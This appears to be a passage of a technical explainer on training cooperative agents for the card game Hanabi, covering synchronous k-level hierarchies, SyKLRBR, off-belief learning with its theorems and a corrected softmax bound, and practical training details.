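The usual test for private conventions, a drop from self-play to cross-play, doesn't work for a k-level hierarchy. Level 5 trains with level 4 and never with another level 5, so a second level-5 agent is an unfamiliar partner even if it comes from the same run. The sequential level-5 agents had private conventions but scored about the same in self-play (17.0) and cross-play (17.2), because the conventions show up only when the agents play with the level they trained with.

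For the same reason, a low self-play score doesn't mean that training has failed. A level that learned mainly to give hints might do badly with a copy of itself but well with a partner that acts on its hints. The score with the training partner doesn't always measure skill either. Level 1 and its random partner average 0.03 points, because the random partner soon loses the game for both of them. Two level-1 agents from different runs average about 4, so level 1 has learned something useful from training games that almost always score zero.

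### Does a changing partner explain the improvement?

Cui and colleagues attribute the success of synchronous training to entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are. All the networks start with small Q-values, so no action stands out at first, and each policy becomes more decisive as its estimates improve. A learner that meets its partner at many stages of this process experiences a mixture of policies that is more random than the partner's final policy. This should make the learner more robust by exposing it to a wider range of positions. It should also make the partner's actions less informative about the hidden cards, so the learner has to rely more on grounded information.

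A small example shows the second effect. Suppose a card is equally likely to be playable or unplayable, and a frozen partner names its colour if it is playable and its rank if it is not. The learner will find that a colour hint means the card is certainly playable. Now suppose that in half of the learner's games, the partner is replaced by an earlier version that chooses between colour and rank with equal probability. Averaged over all games, a playable card gets a colour hint with probability 3/4 and an unplayable one with probability 1/4, so a card that gets a colour hint is playable with probability 3/4. If the earlier version followed the opposite convention, the learner could infer nothing about playability from the hint.

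The agents in these experiments nearly always take the action with the highest Q-value, so each version of a partner is close to deterministic. Most of the randomness must therefore come from differences between versions.

To check that a mixture is less informative, Cui and colleagues trained belief models, networks that predict the hidden cards from a player's history. They trained one on games played by the final level-1 policy and another on games played by snapshots of level 1 saved at ten points during training. They compared the models by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives the true cards more probability. It was 1.58 for the final-policy model and 1.70 for the snapshot model, each with an error of 0.01. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the final-policy model gave the true cards about 13% more probability on a typical prediction.

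The result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly. Mixing policies generally makes actions less informative, so the direction of the difference is unsurprising. Early snapshots also play badly, and part of the difference may arise because their games go differently and produce fewer useful hints. Most importantly, the measurement covers level 1 as a partner, but the losses between runs begin when level 2 is the partner. It also doesn't separate the effect of less informative actions from that of a wider range of positions. Training a level with a frozen collection of its partner's earlier versions would test whether variety is enough, but Cui and colleagues report no such experiment.

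Another difficulty is that self-play usually produces arbitrary conventions, even though its partner also changes throughout training and starts out almost random. A variety of changing partners is not enough to prevent them either. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents each, pairing the members of a population at random. Teams averaged about 23.5 points within a population and 20 across the two. The populations used colour hints in quite different ways, and agents cooperated across populations mainly because they rarely used those hints.

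The direction of influence probably matters as well. In self-play, if one player starts to exploit an accidental habit of the other, both score more, so training reinforces the habit. In a synchronous hierarchy, level 3 may exploit a habit of level 2, but level 2 isn't rewarded for this and may lose the habit at any time. Sequential training has the same one-way influence, but level 2 is frozen, so level 3 has a whole day to learn the habit. Synchronous training may therefore work because the lower level keeps changing and isn't rewarded when the higher level exploits its habits.

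Forkel and colleagues found stronger evidence that randomness discourages arbitrary conventions. They trained Hanabi agents through self-play with a bonus for random choices. With a weight of 0.01 on the bonus, the agents averaged 24.51 points in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.05, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45. Forkel and colleagues also proved that above some finite weight, an idealised form of this training leads to the same policy from every starting point. The proof assumes exact updates and a separate set of adjustable numbers for every possible history, which is impossible in a game as large as Hanabi. The experiment shows that enough randomness can prevent arbitrary conventions in Hanabi even when both players adapt to each other. However, the agents had no levels, so it doesn't show that randomness explains the gain from synchronous training.

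Too much randomness can also stop agents from learning to cooperate. Forkel and colleagues studied a version of the cat-and-dog game in which the first player can give up some of the team's points to show the animal to the second. The second player earns the team 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, and either player can end the game for 1 point. When showing the animal takes away 8 points, showing it and guessing correctly earns a net 2 points. But if training keeps the second player random enough to prevent arbitrary signals, that player also guesses wrong too often, and the first player learns to take the 1 point instead. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

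Some researchers still freeze each level and get variety in another way. *NestRL* (2026) trains robots to work with people. It first trains a set of adaptive level-1 partners, each learning with fixed lower-level policies, and then trains the robot with the whole set, so the robot learns with many fixed partners instead of one that keeps changing.

### Mixing the levels

In a cognitive hierarchy, each level responds to a mixture of all the levels below it. Cui and colleagues trained one synchronously, with mixture weights from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. They left out level 0, unlike Camerer and colleagues in their model of human players, except as the partner for level 1. They report that level 5 met partners from levels 1 to 4 in about 37%, 37%, 20% and 6% of its games. (A Poisson distribution with that mean would actually give 33%, 33%, 22% and 11%.)

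The cognitive hierarchy did slightly worse than the k-level hierarchy, scoring 21.4 in cross-play at level 5 compared with 22.1. At level 2, where both methods train only with a level-1 partner, the scores were almost identical, at 15.8 and 15.7. The difference at higher levels probably reflects the quality of the partners. About three-quarters of level 5's partners came from levels 1 and 2, which average 4.3 and 15.8 points in cross-play. A level-1 partner chooses its hints without regard to whether they are useful, so an agent that infers much from a hint will sometimes lose a life. Cui and colleagues suggest that the mixture of partners made hints less reliable and gave agents less reason to hint at all.

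Expecting low-level players helps in the guessing game, but the partner in the Hanabi tests is another well-trained agent, so training mostly for low-level partners prepares an agent poorly.

Their final method puts most of the weight on the strongest partners. They call it SyKLRBR, short for synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response. The five levels train as before, each with the level directly below, while a sixth machine trains one more agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy. The program chooses that agent's partners with Poisson weights counted down from the top. With n levels, the weight on level j is

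w(j) = e^(−1) / (n − j)!

For n = 5, this gives about 37% to level 5, 37% to level 4, 18% to level 3, 6% to level 2, 1% to level 1 and less than 1% to level 0. Only the extra agent plays in the final tests.

SyKLRBR agents from different runs averaged 23.3 points together, compared with 22.1 for level 5 of the hierarchy. Their self-play score was 23.4, so they lost almost nothing by playing with a partner from another run. Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra agent can adapt during a game. Its network has a memory, and its partners differ in skill and style, so it benefits from identifying which kind it is playing with.

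The experiment doesn't prove that the mixture causes the improvement. The extra agent is added to five existing levels and trains mostly with the two highest, so it is in some ways a sixth level. Cross-play scores had risen with every level, most recently from 21.1 to 22.1. An ordinary level 6 might also have improved on level 5, but the paper doesn't include one for comparison.

### Where the method falls short

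Agents in a synchronous hierarchy are still trained and tested with different partners. Level 5 scores 23.5 with its training partner, its own level 4, but 22.1 in cross-play with other level-5 agents. Cui and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of their method and suggest a possible cause. Level 4 learns from the positions that arise with level 3, but as level 5's partner it must play in positions that level 5 helped to create. Its moves there may be poor or arbitrary, and level 5 still learns to respond to them. The same mismatch occurs at every step of the hierarchy, and Cui and colleagues left how to deal with it to later work.

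SyKLRBR agents can be brittle with partners who use unfamiliar conventions. They averaged 17.6 points with Color Bot and 17.0 with Rank Bot, about six points less than with one another. Agents that learn to rely on grounded information may still misunderstand a partner who relies on conventions.

Outside Hanabi, skill at best-responding can be a weakness when the partner also adapts. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) tested SyKLRBR in three games where the main difficulty is agreeing on one of several workable plans. In one, Task-Relay, two players use various tools to build an object and can aim for any of five finished versions. When all the versions were equally valuable, a five-level SyKLRBR agent earned a normalised score of 88 with partners who always followed one plan, but only 9 with partners who could adapt to several. Sriraman and colleagues explain that each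 agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to choose. Agents can wait this way until the game ends because training with partners who have already settled on a plan teaches them to follow.

This deadlock doesn't occur in every game. When two players had to meet at one of six equally valuable landmarks, the same method scored 94 with adaptive partners. Sriraman and colleagues also describe SyKLRBR as weighting all lower levels equally, whereas Cui and colleagues' original version favours the top two, so the results may not carry over exactly to the original.

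## The off-belief learning rule and what it guarantees

In k-level training, an agent's partner follows the same policy for the whole game. That policy determines both what the partner's past actions reveal about the hidden cards and how the partner will respond to the agent's next move. A random partner works well for interpreting past actions, because random hints carry no private meaning. But it does nothing useful with information, so the agent has no reason to provide any. K-level training addresses this problem by adding levels, but each new level can pick up the habits of the one below.

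In off-belief learning, as Hu and colleagues describe it, an agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed base policy, π0, had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow the learned policy, π1, from then on. Its partner has actually been following π1 all along, so the agent's belief about the past is usually wrong. This error is deliberate, because an agent that never considers why its partner acted can't come to depend on a private code.

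### The rule in formulas

As before, τ is one player's action-observation history. Let ω stand for the full history of the game, including everything that player can't see. The player's belief about ω, on the assumption that π0 chose every past action, is

B0(ω | τ) ∝ C(ω) × π0(a_1 | τ_1) × π0(a_2 | τ_2) × …

Here C(ω) is the probability of the chance events in ω, such as the order of the deck. The other factors are the probabilities that π0 would have chosen each past action, given what the acting player knew at the time. Any full history that conflicts with τ gets probability zero.

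Now let V1(ω) be the average future reward if the game stands at ω and everyone follows π1 from there. The counterfactual value of a history combines the two policies:

V(τ) = Σ over ω of B0(ω | τ) × V1(ω)

It is counterfactual because it answers a question about a game that nobody plays, in which the players switch from π0 to π1 at exactly this moment. The value of a particular action a is

Q(τ, a) = Σ over ω of B0(ω | τ) × E[r + V1(ω′)]

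where r is the immediate reward and ω′ is the full history after the action. The expectation E covers any chance events that follow, such as drawing a card.

The learned policy then chooses actions by a softmax, which gives better actions exponentially higher probabilities:

π1(a | τ) = exp(Q(τ, a)/T) / Σ over a′ of exp(Q(τ, a′)/T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. As T falls towards 0, the player almost always takes the best action, choosing with equal probability among any that tie exactly for best. The off-belief operator is the whole procedure that turns π0 into π1.

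When Alice evaluates an action using the formula for Q, V1(ω′) includes Bob's reply. Bob also follows π1, so he will interpret her action as if π0 had chosen it. Alice takes this into account and doesn't expect him to understand a hint that has meaning only by agreement between them.

### What a random base policy leaves in

The usual choice for π0 is a policy that picks actions at random. If each action has the same probability whatever the hidden cards are, the π0 factors are equal for every ω that fits the player's history, and they cancel. What remains is the grounded belief:

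B_G(ω | τ) ∝ C(ω) if ω is consistent with τ, and 0 otherwise

A player with this belief still uses everything the rules reveal. In the first section's example, the player gives the card hinted as green a 3/10 chance of being playable and draws no conclusion from the partner's decision to point at it.

An action can therefore still convey information, but only through its literal effect. Showing someone a card reveals its identity even if the player who showed it chose to do so at random. Because future players follow π1 and make good use of what they see, Alice also has a reason to take such an action even when it lowers her immediate reward. In the Rational Speech Acts model, she is like a pragmatic speaker talking to a literal listener.

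A sensible Alice will tend to hint at cards that Bob can use, so Bob could infer something about his hand from her choice, but he ignores this information. An optimal grounded policy takes the best action at every history, assuming the grounded belief is correct and everyone follows the same policy afterwards. It is optimal only under that belief, and players who share a convention may score more.

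### The pet game worked by hand

Hu and colleagues illustrate the rule with the original version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She has four options:

- End the game, for a score of 1.
- Remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which costs 5.
- Switch on a light, which is free.
- Leave the light off, which is also free.

If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob then guesses the animal or ends the game himself. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess loses 10, and ending the game earns 0.5.

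Bob moves last, so we start with his choice. If he can see the pet, he names it and earns 10. If he sees only the light, and it is on, he still considers a cat and a dog equally likely, because a random Alice switches it on with probability 1/4 for either pet. A guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average, so he prefers to end the game for 0.5. The same reasoning applies when the light is off.

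Alice expects Bob to play this way. Removing the barrier to show him the pet is worth −5 + 10 = 5, ending the game is worth 1, and either light signal is worth 0.5. She therefore removes the barrier, and the team scores 5. These figures are for T close to 0. At T = 1 she still removes the barrier about 97% of the time.

If Bob acted randomly in the future as well as in the past, Alice would instead end the game for 1. A random Bob earns (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17, whether or not he can see the pet, so showing it to him is worth about −4.8 and using the light about 0.17. Players trained together by self-play can agree on a code for the light and earn 10, but half of all pairs from different runs will have opposite codes.

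| Method | Past actions read as | Future actions expected from | Alice's choice | Score within a run | Average score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Learned policy | Learned policy | Light code | 10 | 0 |
| Best response to a random partner | Random | Random partner | End the game | 1 | 1 |
| Off-belief learning | Random | Learned policy | Show the pet | 5 | 5 |

A simpler game in Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) helps explain how agents reach the grounded solution during training. Alice sees a red or blue card and can send Bob the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. A correct guess wins $5. Suppose Alice begins with a private code in which 1 means blue. Bob keeps treating the numbers as random, so he guesses the right colour only half the time and the code earns $2.50 on average. Showing the card earns $4. Alice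 gradually learns that her code doesn't help Bob guess and starts paying to show the card. If showing it cost more than $2.50, she would do better to let Bob guess.

### The same game at level 2

K-level training can also find the revealing move, but it needs a second level. At level 1, Alice trains with a Bob who plays randomly and learns to end the game. Bob trains with an Alice who plays randomly and shows him the pet a quarter of the time, so he learns to name it when he sees it and to end the game otherwise. The level-2 Alice trains with this Bob and learns to show him the pet, which is now worth 5.

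The level-2 Bob, however, trains with the level-1 Alice, who always ends the game before he can act. He practices naming the pet only if she sometimes makes a random move. Off-belief learning avoids this problem because Bob learns from the histories that π0 produces, and a random π0 produces all of them.

In a cognitive hierarchy, the result depends on the proportion of partners at each level. If the level-2 Alice expects a random Bob half the time and a level-1 Bob the other half, showing the pet is worth ½ × (−4.83) + ½ × 5, or about 0.1. She therefore ends the game for a payoff of 1, even though half of her partners would use the information perfectly.

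In Hu and colleagues' published runs of this game, cognitive hierarchies missed the grounded solution, but a mixture of levels doesn't have to miss it. The level-2 Alice shows the pet whenever she expects more than about 59% of her partners to be at level 1. With the Poisson mean of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommend for human players, the share is 60%, and showing the pet is worth 1.07, which is just enough. Even with equal weights, exact calculation leads Alice to show the pet at level 3, where two-thirds of her partners can use what she shows them and the move is worth about 1.7. The failure in the published runs is therefore evidence about particular weights and training settings.

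### Why there is only one answer

Hu and colleagues prove four theorems about the exact version of the rule, without the approximations that neural networks introduce. They assume that the game ends after a limited number of steps and that one player acts at a time. They also assume that the base policy, π0, gives every legal action a nonzero probability, since otherwise a player could see an action that π0 never takes, which would leave the player's belief undefined.

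The first theorem is that a given π0 and a temperature above zero lead to exactly one π1. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last step there are no future actions, so the values depend only on the rewards and B0, and the softmax turns them into a single set of action probabilities. At the step before, the future policy is already known, which determines the values and therefore the probabilities. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the game.

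This works because B0 depends only on π0, which never changes. Self-play has no such fixed starting point. Bob's best response to the light depends on when Alice switches it on, and when she should switch it on depends on how he will respond. Both codes are self-consistent, and backward induction can't choose between them.

Uniqueness also prevents the policy from favouring one colour over another without a reason in the rules. Exchanging red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi leaves the game and a random π0 unchanged, so exchanging them in π1 must also give a valid solution. There is only one solution, so the exchange must leave π1 unchanged too. Other-Play requires the designer to list such symmetries in advance, whereas off-belief learning respects them without a list.

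Two designers who agree on the game, π0 and T will therefore arrive at the same policy if they can calculate it exactly, and their agents will score as much together as each does with copies of itself. This guarantee does not ensure a high score, and it applies only to partners who use the same method from the same base policy.

### Improvement and equilibrium

The second theorem compares a team that follows π1 with a team that follows π0. The new team scores at least as much, apart from a small loss that comes from the randomness of the softmax:

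J(π1, π1) ≥ J(π0, π0) − t_max × ε

Here t_max is the maximum number of steps in the game, and ε is the most the softmax can lose at one step compared with taking the best action.

π1 is built on a false belief, but the proof of its guarantee uses the one situation in which that belief is true. If a team follows π0 up to some step and π1 afterwards, the player acting at the switch is right to believe that everyone has followed π0 so far, so Q gives the true value of each action. Choosing with π1 at that step is then at least as good as choosing with π0, up to ε, so moving the switch one step earlier lowers the expected return by at most ε. Moving it from the end of the game to the beginning replaces π0 completely and lowers the expected return by at most t_max × ε.

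The pet game has two steps. If both players choose at random, the team averages −0.875. If Bob switches to π1 and Alice stays random, the average rises to 1.75. If Alice also switches, it rises to 5.

The guarantee is weak when π0 is random, because random players score close to zero in Hanabi and any competent agent would meet it. It becomes more useful when designers repeat the procedure with π1 as the new base policy. Each policy then scores at least about as well with a copy of itself as the previous one did, though the guarantee doesn't cover play with other partners.

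The third theorem covers the case where this repetition converges, so that applying the operator to π returns π. The assumption about the past is then true at every step, because the partner really has been following the base policy. Every action that a player favours is close to the best available, so a player who changed policy while the partner kept to π could gain at most ε at each remaining step, or t_max × ε in total. The policy is therefore an approximate equilibrium from any point in the game, including positions that the players rarely reach.

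The theorem doesn't establish that applying the rule repeatedly will converge, and the equilibrium may not be a good one. In the pet game, the policy converges after one application. Alice's values for the two light signals are equal, so she uses each equally often for cats and dogs. When her policy becomes the new base, Bob still learns nothing from the light, and the next application returns the same policy. The team stays at 5 points, although both light codes are equilibria worth 10.

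### Why the result is grounded play

By the fourth theorem, the rule produces an optimal grounded policy as T goes to 0, provided that π0's choices depend only on what all the players can see. But π0 doesn't have to choose uniformly; it could play cards 90% of the time, for example, or hint more often early in the game.

The proof uses the formula for B0. If π0 depends only on public information, each of its factors is the same for every full history the player considers possible. The factors cancel, as they did for the uniform policy, so B0 equals the grounded belief. As the temperature approaches zero, the player's policy becomes an optimal grounded policy by definition, because it puts all its probability on the actions that are best under that belief when everyone follows the same policy later.

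Many base policies lead to the same kind of play, so the designer's choice matters less than it does in models of human reasoning, where different assumptions about level 0 can predict quite different behaviour. But if a base policy reacts to private cards, its actions carry extra meaning, and agents will learn to rely on that meaning.

### A correction to the softmax bound

The second and third theorems depend on the size of ε. In an appendix lemma, Hu and colleagues put it at T/e, about 0.37T. That value is correct for two actions but not for three or more.

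The problem appears in a small example with T = 1 and three actions worth 0, −1.46 and −1.46. Since exp(−1.46) is about 0.232, the softmax chooses the best action with probability 1/1.464, or 0.683, and each of the others with probability 0.159. The average value is about −0.46, so the player loses about 0.46 compared with always taking the best action, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 0.37.

The largest value that x × exp(−x/T) can take is T/e, which limits how much the player can lose through a single action that is x worse than the best one. When several actions are worse, their losses add up.

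*Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) contains a bound that holds for any number of actions N:

ε ≤ T × W((N − 1)/e)

W is the Lambert function, so W(x) is the number w for which w × exp(w) = x. The loss reaches this bound when all the inferior actions are equally bad and worse than the best by a specific amount. The bound is 0.28T for two actions, 0.46T for three, and 1.52T for the 20 actions of two-player Hanabi.

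A looser bound, ε ≤ T ln N, is easier to use. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves it, and it also follows from a short argument. Of all probability distributions over the actions, the softmax has the highest sum of average value and T times entropy. Always taking the best action has zero entropy, so its sum is the maximum value. The softmax's sum is at least that high and its entropy is at most ln N, so its average value falls short of the maximum by at most T ln N.

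With this correction, the second theorem becomes

J(π1, π1) ≥ J(π0, π0) − t_max × T ln N

and the third changes in the same way. The difference can matter at a fixed temperature. Over 70 turns with 20 actions and T = 0.01, the original bound would allow a total loss of 0.26 points. The simple replacement allows 2.1 and the exact one 1.07. All of these are worst cases, and a player would have to face an unusually unfortunate set of values on every turn to lose that much.

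Losses accumulate similarly in ordinary single-agent learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) shows that the long-run error from a softmax with a fixed temperature T is at most T ln N/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the number of steps.

The correction doesn't change Hu and colleagues' conclusions. Both T ln N and T/e go to 0 as T does, so the improvement and equilibrium results still hold in the limit. The uniqueness result doesn't depend on the lemma.

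### When players move at the same time

Backward induction fails if two players act at once. Each player's best action then depends on what the other does under π1 at that same step, so neither can be determined before the other in the proof. In the lever game, for example, Alice should choose the third lever if she expects Bob to choose it, and the same goes for Bob. At a low temperature, every lever has a separate solution of this kind.

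One remedy is to pretend that the players take turns. Alice chooses first, Bob chooses without seeing what she did, and the rewards stay the same. Bob now treats Alice's hidden choice as a past action that came from π0, and the uniqueness proof applies again.

In the lever game, off-belief learning gives a unique but poor result. It removes the arbitrary choice but doesn't find the lever on which both players could have agreed. Bob expects Alice to choose randomly, so he faces the same nine-way tie as a level-1 player and splits his choice evenly among the 1-point levers. Alice expects this and does the same, so they average only 0.11 points.

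The order of moves can also change the outcome. Suppose that Alice chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and the team receives the following scores:

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 10 | −5 |
| Alice chooses down | 0 | 9 |

If Alice nominally goes first, Bob treats her choice as random. Left is worth 5 to him on average and right 2, so he chooses left. Alice expects this and chooses up, and they score 10. If Bob nominally goes first, Alice treats his choice as random. Up is worth 2.5 to her on average and down 4.5, so she chooses down. Bob expects this and chooses right, and they score 9.

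Either order works well enough for a team that shares it. But if two designers pick different orders, an Alice who chooses up may be paired with a Bob who chooses right, and the team scores −5. The opposite pairing scores 0. The designers must therefore also agree on the order of moves in advance, although the rules of the game give them no reason to prefer either. Hanabi avoids this problem because its players take turns.

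### Random legal hints reveal a little

A smaller problem, specific to Hanabi, is that the natural base policy picks uniformly among the legal actions, but the number of legal hints depends on the recipient's hand.

Suppose Alice can play or discard any of her five cards and has tokens to give hints. If Bob's hand contains two colours and two ranks, she has four legal hints and 14 legal actions. If it contains five colours and five ranks, she has ten legal hints and 20 legal actions. A random Alice takes any particular action with probability 1/14 in the first case and 1/20 in the second. Whatever she does, even if she discards a card, Bob should shift his belief towards the less varied hand by a factor of 20/14, or about 1.4. The effect disappears when the team has no tokens left, since she then can't give any hints.

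The fourth theorem doesn't apply exactly to this base policy, because the policy's choices depend on cards that are hidden from one of the players. The other three theorems still apply. Training from this policy still has a unique solution, but the belief behind that solution differs very slightly from the grounded one.

Fukushima and colleagues measured how much a similar leak matters in simulated games. They compared how often a player's chosen cards failed with how often they should fail if hints carried only their literal content. With a partner who picked uniformly among legal hints, the actual failure rate was 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points below the expected rate, depending on how the player chose cards. For a player who played a random card on half of its turns, the expected rate was 71.1% and the actual rate was 70.6%. Because the partner randomised among legal hints rather than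 all legal actions, these figures are only a rough guide to the leak in off-belief learning.

The leak disappears if the partner instead picks one of the other player's five cards at random and names its colour or its rank with equal probability. A hint that touches k cards then has probability k/10, and the receiver can see k, so the hint is equally likely under every hand that fits it. The partner must also decide whether to hint, play or discard independently of the other player's hand. In about 2.06 million simulated plays with partners of this kind, Fukushima and colleagues found a difference of −0.01 percentage points between the predicted and actual failure rates, which is zero within the margin of error.

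## Training off-belief policies in a large game

The off-belief rule defines a single policy, but calculating it exactly requires a belief and a set of action values for every history a player could face. This is easy in the pet game, but Hanabi's deck alone has about 10^56 distinguishable orders, so researchers need a method that learns from a sample of games.

Hu and colleagues first describe a simple method called Q-OBL. The players follow π0 up to some turn t and π1 from then on, and the program updates π1's values only for turn t. Because π0 chose all the earlier actions, the hidden cards at turn t occur with the probabilities π0 implies, so the program doesn't need to calculate a belief. Learning converges if the program keeps a separate value for every history and π0 gives every action a nonzero probability.

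The drawback is that π1 gets almost no training on the positions it will encounter. If every turn has 20 legal actions, random players reproduce a particular sequence of ten moves about once in 10^13 games. In Hanabi they also tend to lose all three lives early, so they hardly ever reach a position with several stacks well under way.

Hu and colleagues therefore used learned-belief off-belief learning for Hanabi. In this method, π1 plays the real games, so training covers the positions that good play reaches. A neural network called a belief model supplies the beliefs a player would hold in those positions if π0 had chosen all the past actions.

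### Training the belief model

The belief model takes one player's history and predicts that player's own hand. The program trains it on games in which everyone follows π0, with the true hands stored as the correct answers. The order of the deck is also hidden, but no player has seen it or acted on it, so every order of the remaining cards is equally likely.

The model predicts the cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest. If a hand h contains n cards, the loss that training tries to reduce is

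L(h | τ) = −Σ from k = 1 to n of log p(h_k | τ, h_1, …, h_(k−1))

The loss is low when the model gives the true cards a high probability. The model predicts the five cards in turn, so it needs only 25 outputs, one for each kind of card. Predicting all five at once would take 25^5 outputs, or nearly 10 million. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, because the cards in a hand aren't independent. The deck has only one red 5, for example, so if the model predicts that the oldest card is the red 5, none of the others can be.

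*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) lists the layers of a belief network of this kind for Hanabi. The network summarises the history in 512 numbers, adds 64 more that encode the card it has just predicted, and turns these into 25 scores for the next card. The belief network has about 7 million trainable weights, and the accompanying policy network has 5.9 million.

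Any π0 that ignores private cards would work in theory, but Hu and colleagues chose uniformly random play because it produces varied games, which give the belief model more to learn from.

### One turn of Hanabi

Once the belief model is ready, the program trains π1. At every turn it plays out a short imaginary continuation beside the real game, called a fictitious transition. On Alice's turn it works as follows:

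1. Alice's policy chooses an action from her real history.
2. The belief model draws a hand for Alice from the same history. The program copies the game and gives her this fictitious hand in the copy.
3. The program applies Alice's action to both games. This is possible because the two games look the same to her.
4. In the copy, the current π1 chooses Bob's reply. Bob sees the fictitious hand.
5. The program adds the rewards from these two moves to the network's estimate of what the team can earn from Alice's next turn onwards. The sum is the training target. The program then discards the copy, and the real game continues.

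With a prime for everything that happens in the copy, the target is

G′_t = r′_t + γ r′_(t+1) + γ² max over a of Q(τ′_(t+2), a)

and the loss for the policy network, whose weights are θ, is

L(θ | τ) = ½ Σ over t of [G′_t − Q_θ(τ_t, a_t)]²

The Q in the target comes from a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

Suppose Bob gives Alice the green hint from the first section at the start of the game, and the card he points to is a green 1. Alice plays it and scores a point in the real game. But the belief model was trained on random hints, so it samples a 1 for that card only about three times in ten, and this time it samples a green 4. In the copy, the play fails and the team loses a life. Bob then gives a hint, which earns no points by itself, and the network's estimate of the value at Alice's next turn is, say, 14.2 points. The target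 is 0 + 0 + 0.999² × 14.2, or about 14.17.

An ordinary Q-learner would take its target from the real game. If the network valued Alice's next turn there at 15 points, the target would be 1 + 0.999² × 15, or about 15.97. Over many games, this learner would learn that the cards Bob points to are often playable, and rely on it. In off-belief learning, the play succeeds in about 30% of the copies whatever Bob's habits are, so Alice gains nothing by guessing why he chose the card.

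The same procedure rewards useful hints. When Bob gives a hint, the copy replaces his cards but keeps Alice's real ones. If she learns enough from the hint to play a card, the point she scores in reply counts towards Bob's target.

### Why grounded beliefs as an input are not enough

It would be simpler to calculate the grounded belief and give it to an ordinary Q-learner as an extra input, but Hu and colleagues point out that the agents would still develop conventions and the belief would lose its meaning.

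Suppose the input gives Alice's green card a 30% chance of being playable, but Bob has come to name colours only for playable cards. Alice succeeds every time she plays such a card, so she learns to play after a colour hint even when the input gives only a 30% chance. If she saw only the belief and not the hint, the two players could still use the changes that Bob's hints make to the belief as a code. The fictitious hand prevents this because it changes the rewards that Alice learns from, not just the information she receives.

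### How the practical target differs from the exact rule

This practical target generally differs from the exact rule, although Hu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The exact rule values an action by V1(ω′), which keeps the same hidden cards until the game ends. The practical target keeps the fictitious hand only until Alice's next turn, then uses Q, which averages over newly drawn hands. Bob has by then chosen his reply with π1, so the reply carries information about Alice's cards, but the new hands are drawn as if it were random.

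A small game shows the difference. Alice holds a card that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only Bob can see it. She can end the game for 0.4 points or pass the turn to Bob. He can end it for 0.1 points or pass the turn back to Alice, who then plays the card or declines. Playing it earns 1 point if it is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad, while declining earns 0.

Alice infers nothing from Bob's decision to let her play, so she values playing at ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and always plays. Bob expects this, so he lets her play only when her card is good. Under the exact rule, passing the turn to him is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, so Alice passes. Under the practical target, passing is worth ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.175, so she ends the game instead.

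The practical target can therefore make Alice underestimate how much Bob's good judgement will help later. The proof of policy improvement uses the exact values, so it doesn't automatically apply to agents trained this way. Playing each copy to the end of the game would remove the difference, but would take much more computation. The difference doesn't arise in the pet game because each player acts only once. It is unclear how much it matters in Hanabi.

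### Memory, stored targets and parallel games

The fictitious hand causes a problem for networks with memory. Bob has seen Alice's real cards throughout the game, so an ordinary memory network would have stored information about them. In the copy, that information would conflict with the fictitious hand he now sees.

Hu and colleagues solved this with a network called a public-LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) carries a running summary from one turn to the next. In this version, the summary covers only public information, such as hints, plays and discards, so it is valid in both the real game and the copy. A separate part of the network, which has no memory, takes the partner's current hand as input. Bob loses little by not remembering Alice's earlier hands, because every card he has seen in her hand is either still there or now face up on the table.

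The copies also make it harder to calculate targets. Ordinary Q-learning with a memory network can recompute all the targets for a stored game by running the network through the game once. Off-belief learning would have to branch into a different copy at every turn, so the program calculates each target during play and stores it with the real game. A stored target could become outdated as the network improves, but the program produces new games so quickly that it uses each one only four or five times before replacing it. Hu and colleagues found training fairly stable.

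To reach this speed, the program runs 80 threads with 80 games each, or 6,400 games at once. When a game needs a decision from a network, its thread sends the request and moves on to another game instead of waiting. The program groups many requests and processes them together. It trains the policy more often on games where the value estimates were furthest off. It samples games for the belief model without these priorities, because they would skew the card frequencies the model has to learn.

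For level 2, the program trains a new belief model on games played by level 1, then uses that model to train a new policy. Each higher level repeats these steps. Both networks can start from the previous level's weights, which saves time because much of what they have learned still applies. This starting point would not affect the result if the calculations were exact, but with neural networks it may help carry one level's peculiarities into the next.

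### What to monitor during training

The most direct check is whether the belief model draws possible hands. A drawn hand may contradict a hint or contain a card already on the table, and the standard Hanabi software includes a checker that detects this. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tracked how often the model could produce a valid hand while they trained level 1 in a version of Hanabi with two lives. The success rate fell steadily, even when the model had ten attempts per turn. The cause is covariate shift, since the model was trained on random players' short games but was being applied to the longer games of a competent policy.

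A model can draw only valid hands and still give them the wrong probabilities. If it made the green card in the example a 1 in 60% of its draws, every hand could pass the checker, yet Alice would learn to trust Bob's hints too much. Comparing the draws with the true hands in π1's games wouldn't reveal the error, because those hands reflect Bob's reasons for hinting. A better test compares the model with exact grounded beliefs in positions simple enough to calculate, such as the one in the example.

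A second check is the gap between self-play and cross-play. Unlike in k-level training, this comparison is informative here, because each off-belief policy expects its partner to follow the same policy from now on. Cui and colleagues express the gap as a percentage of the self-play score:

gap = 100 × (SP − XP)/SP

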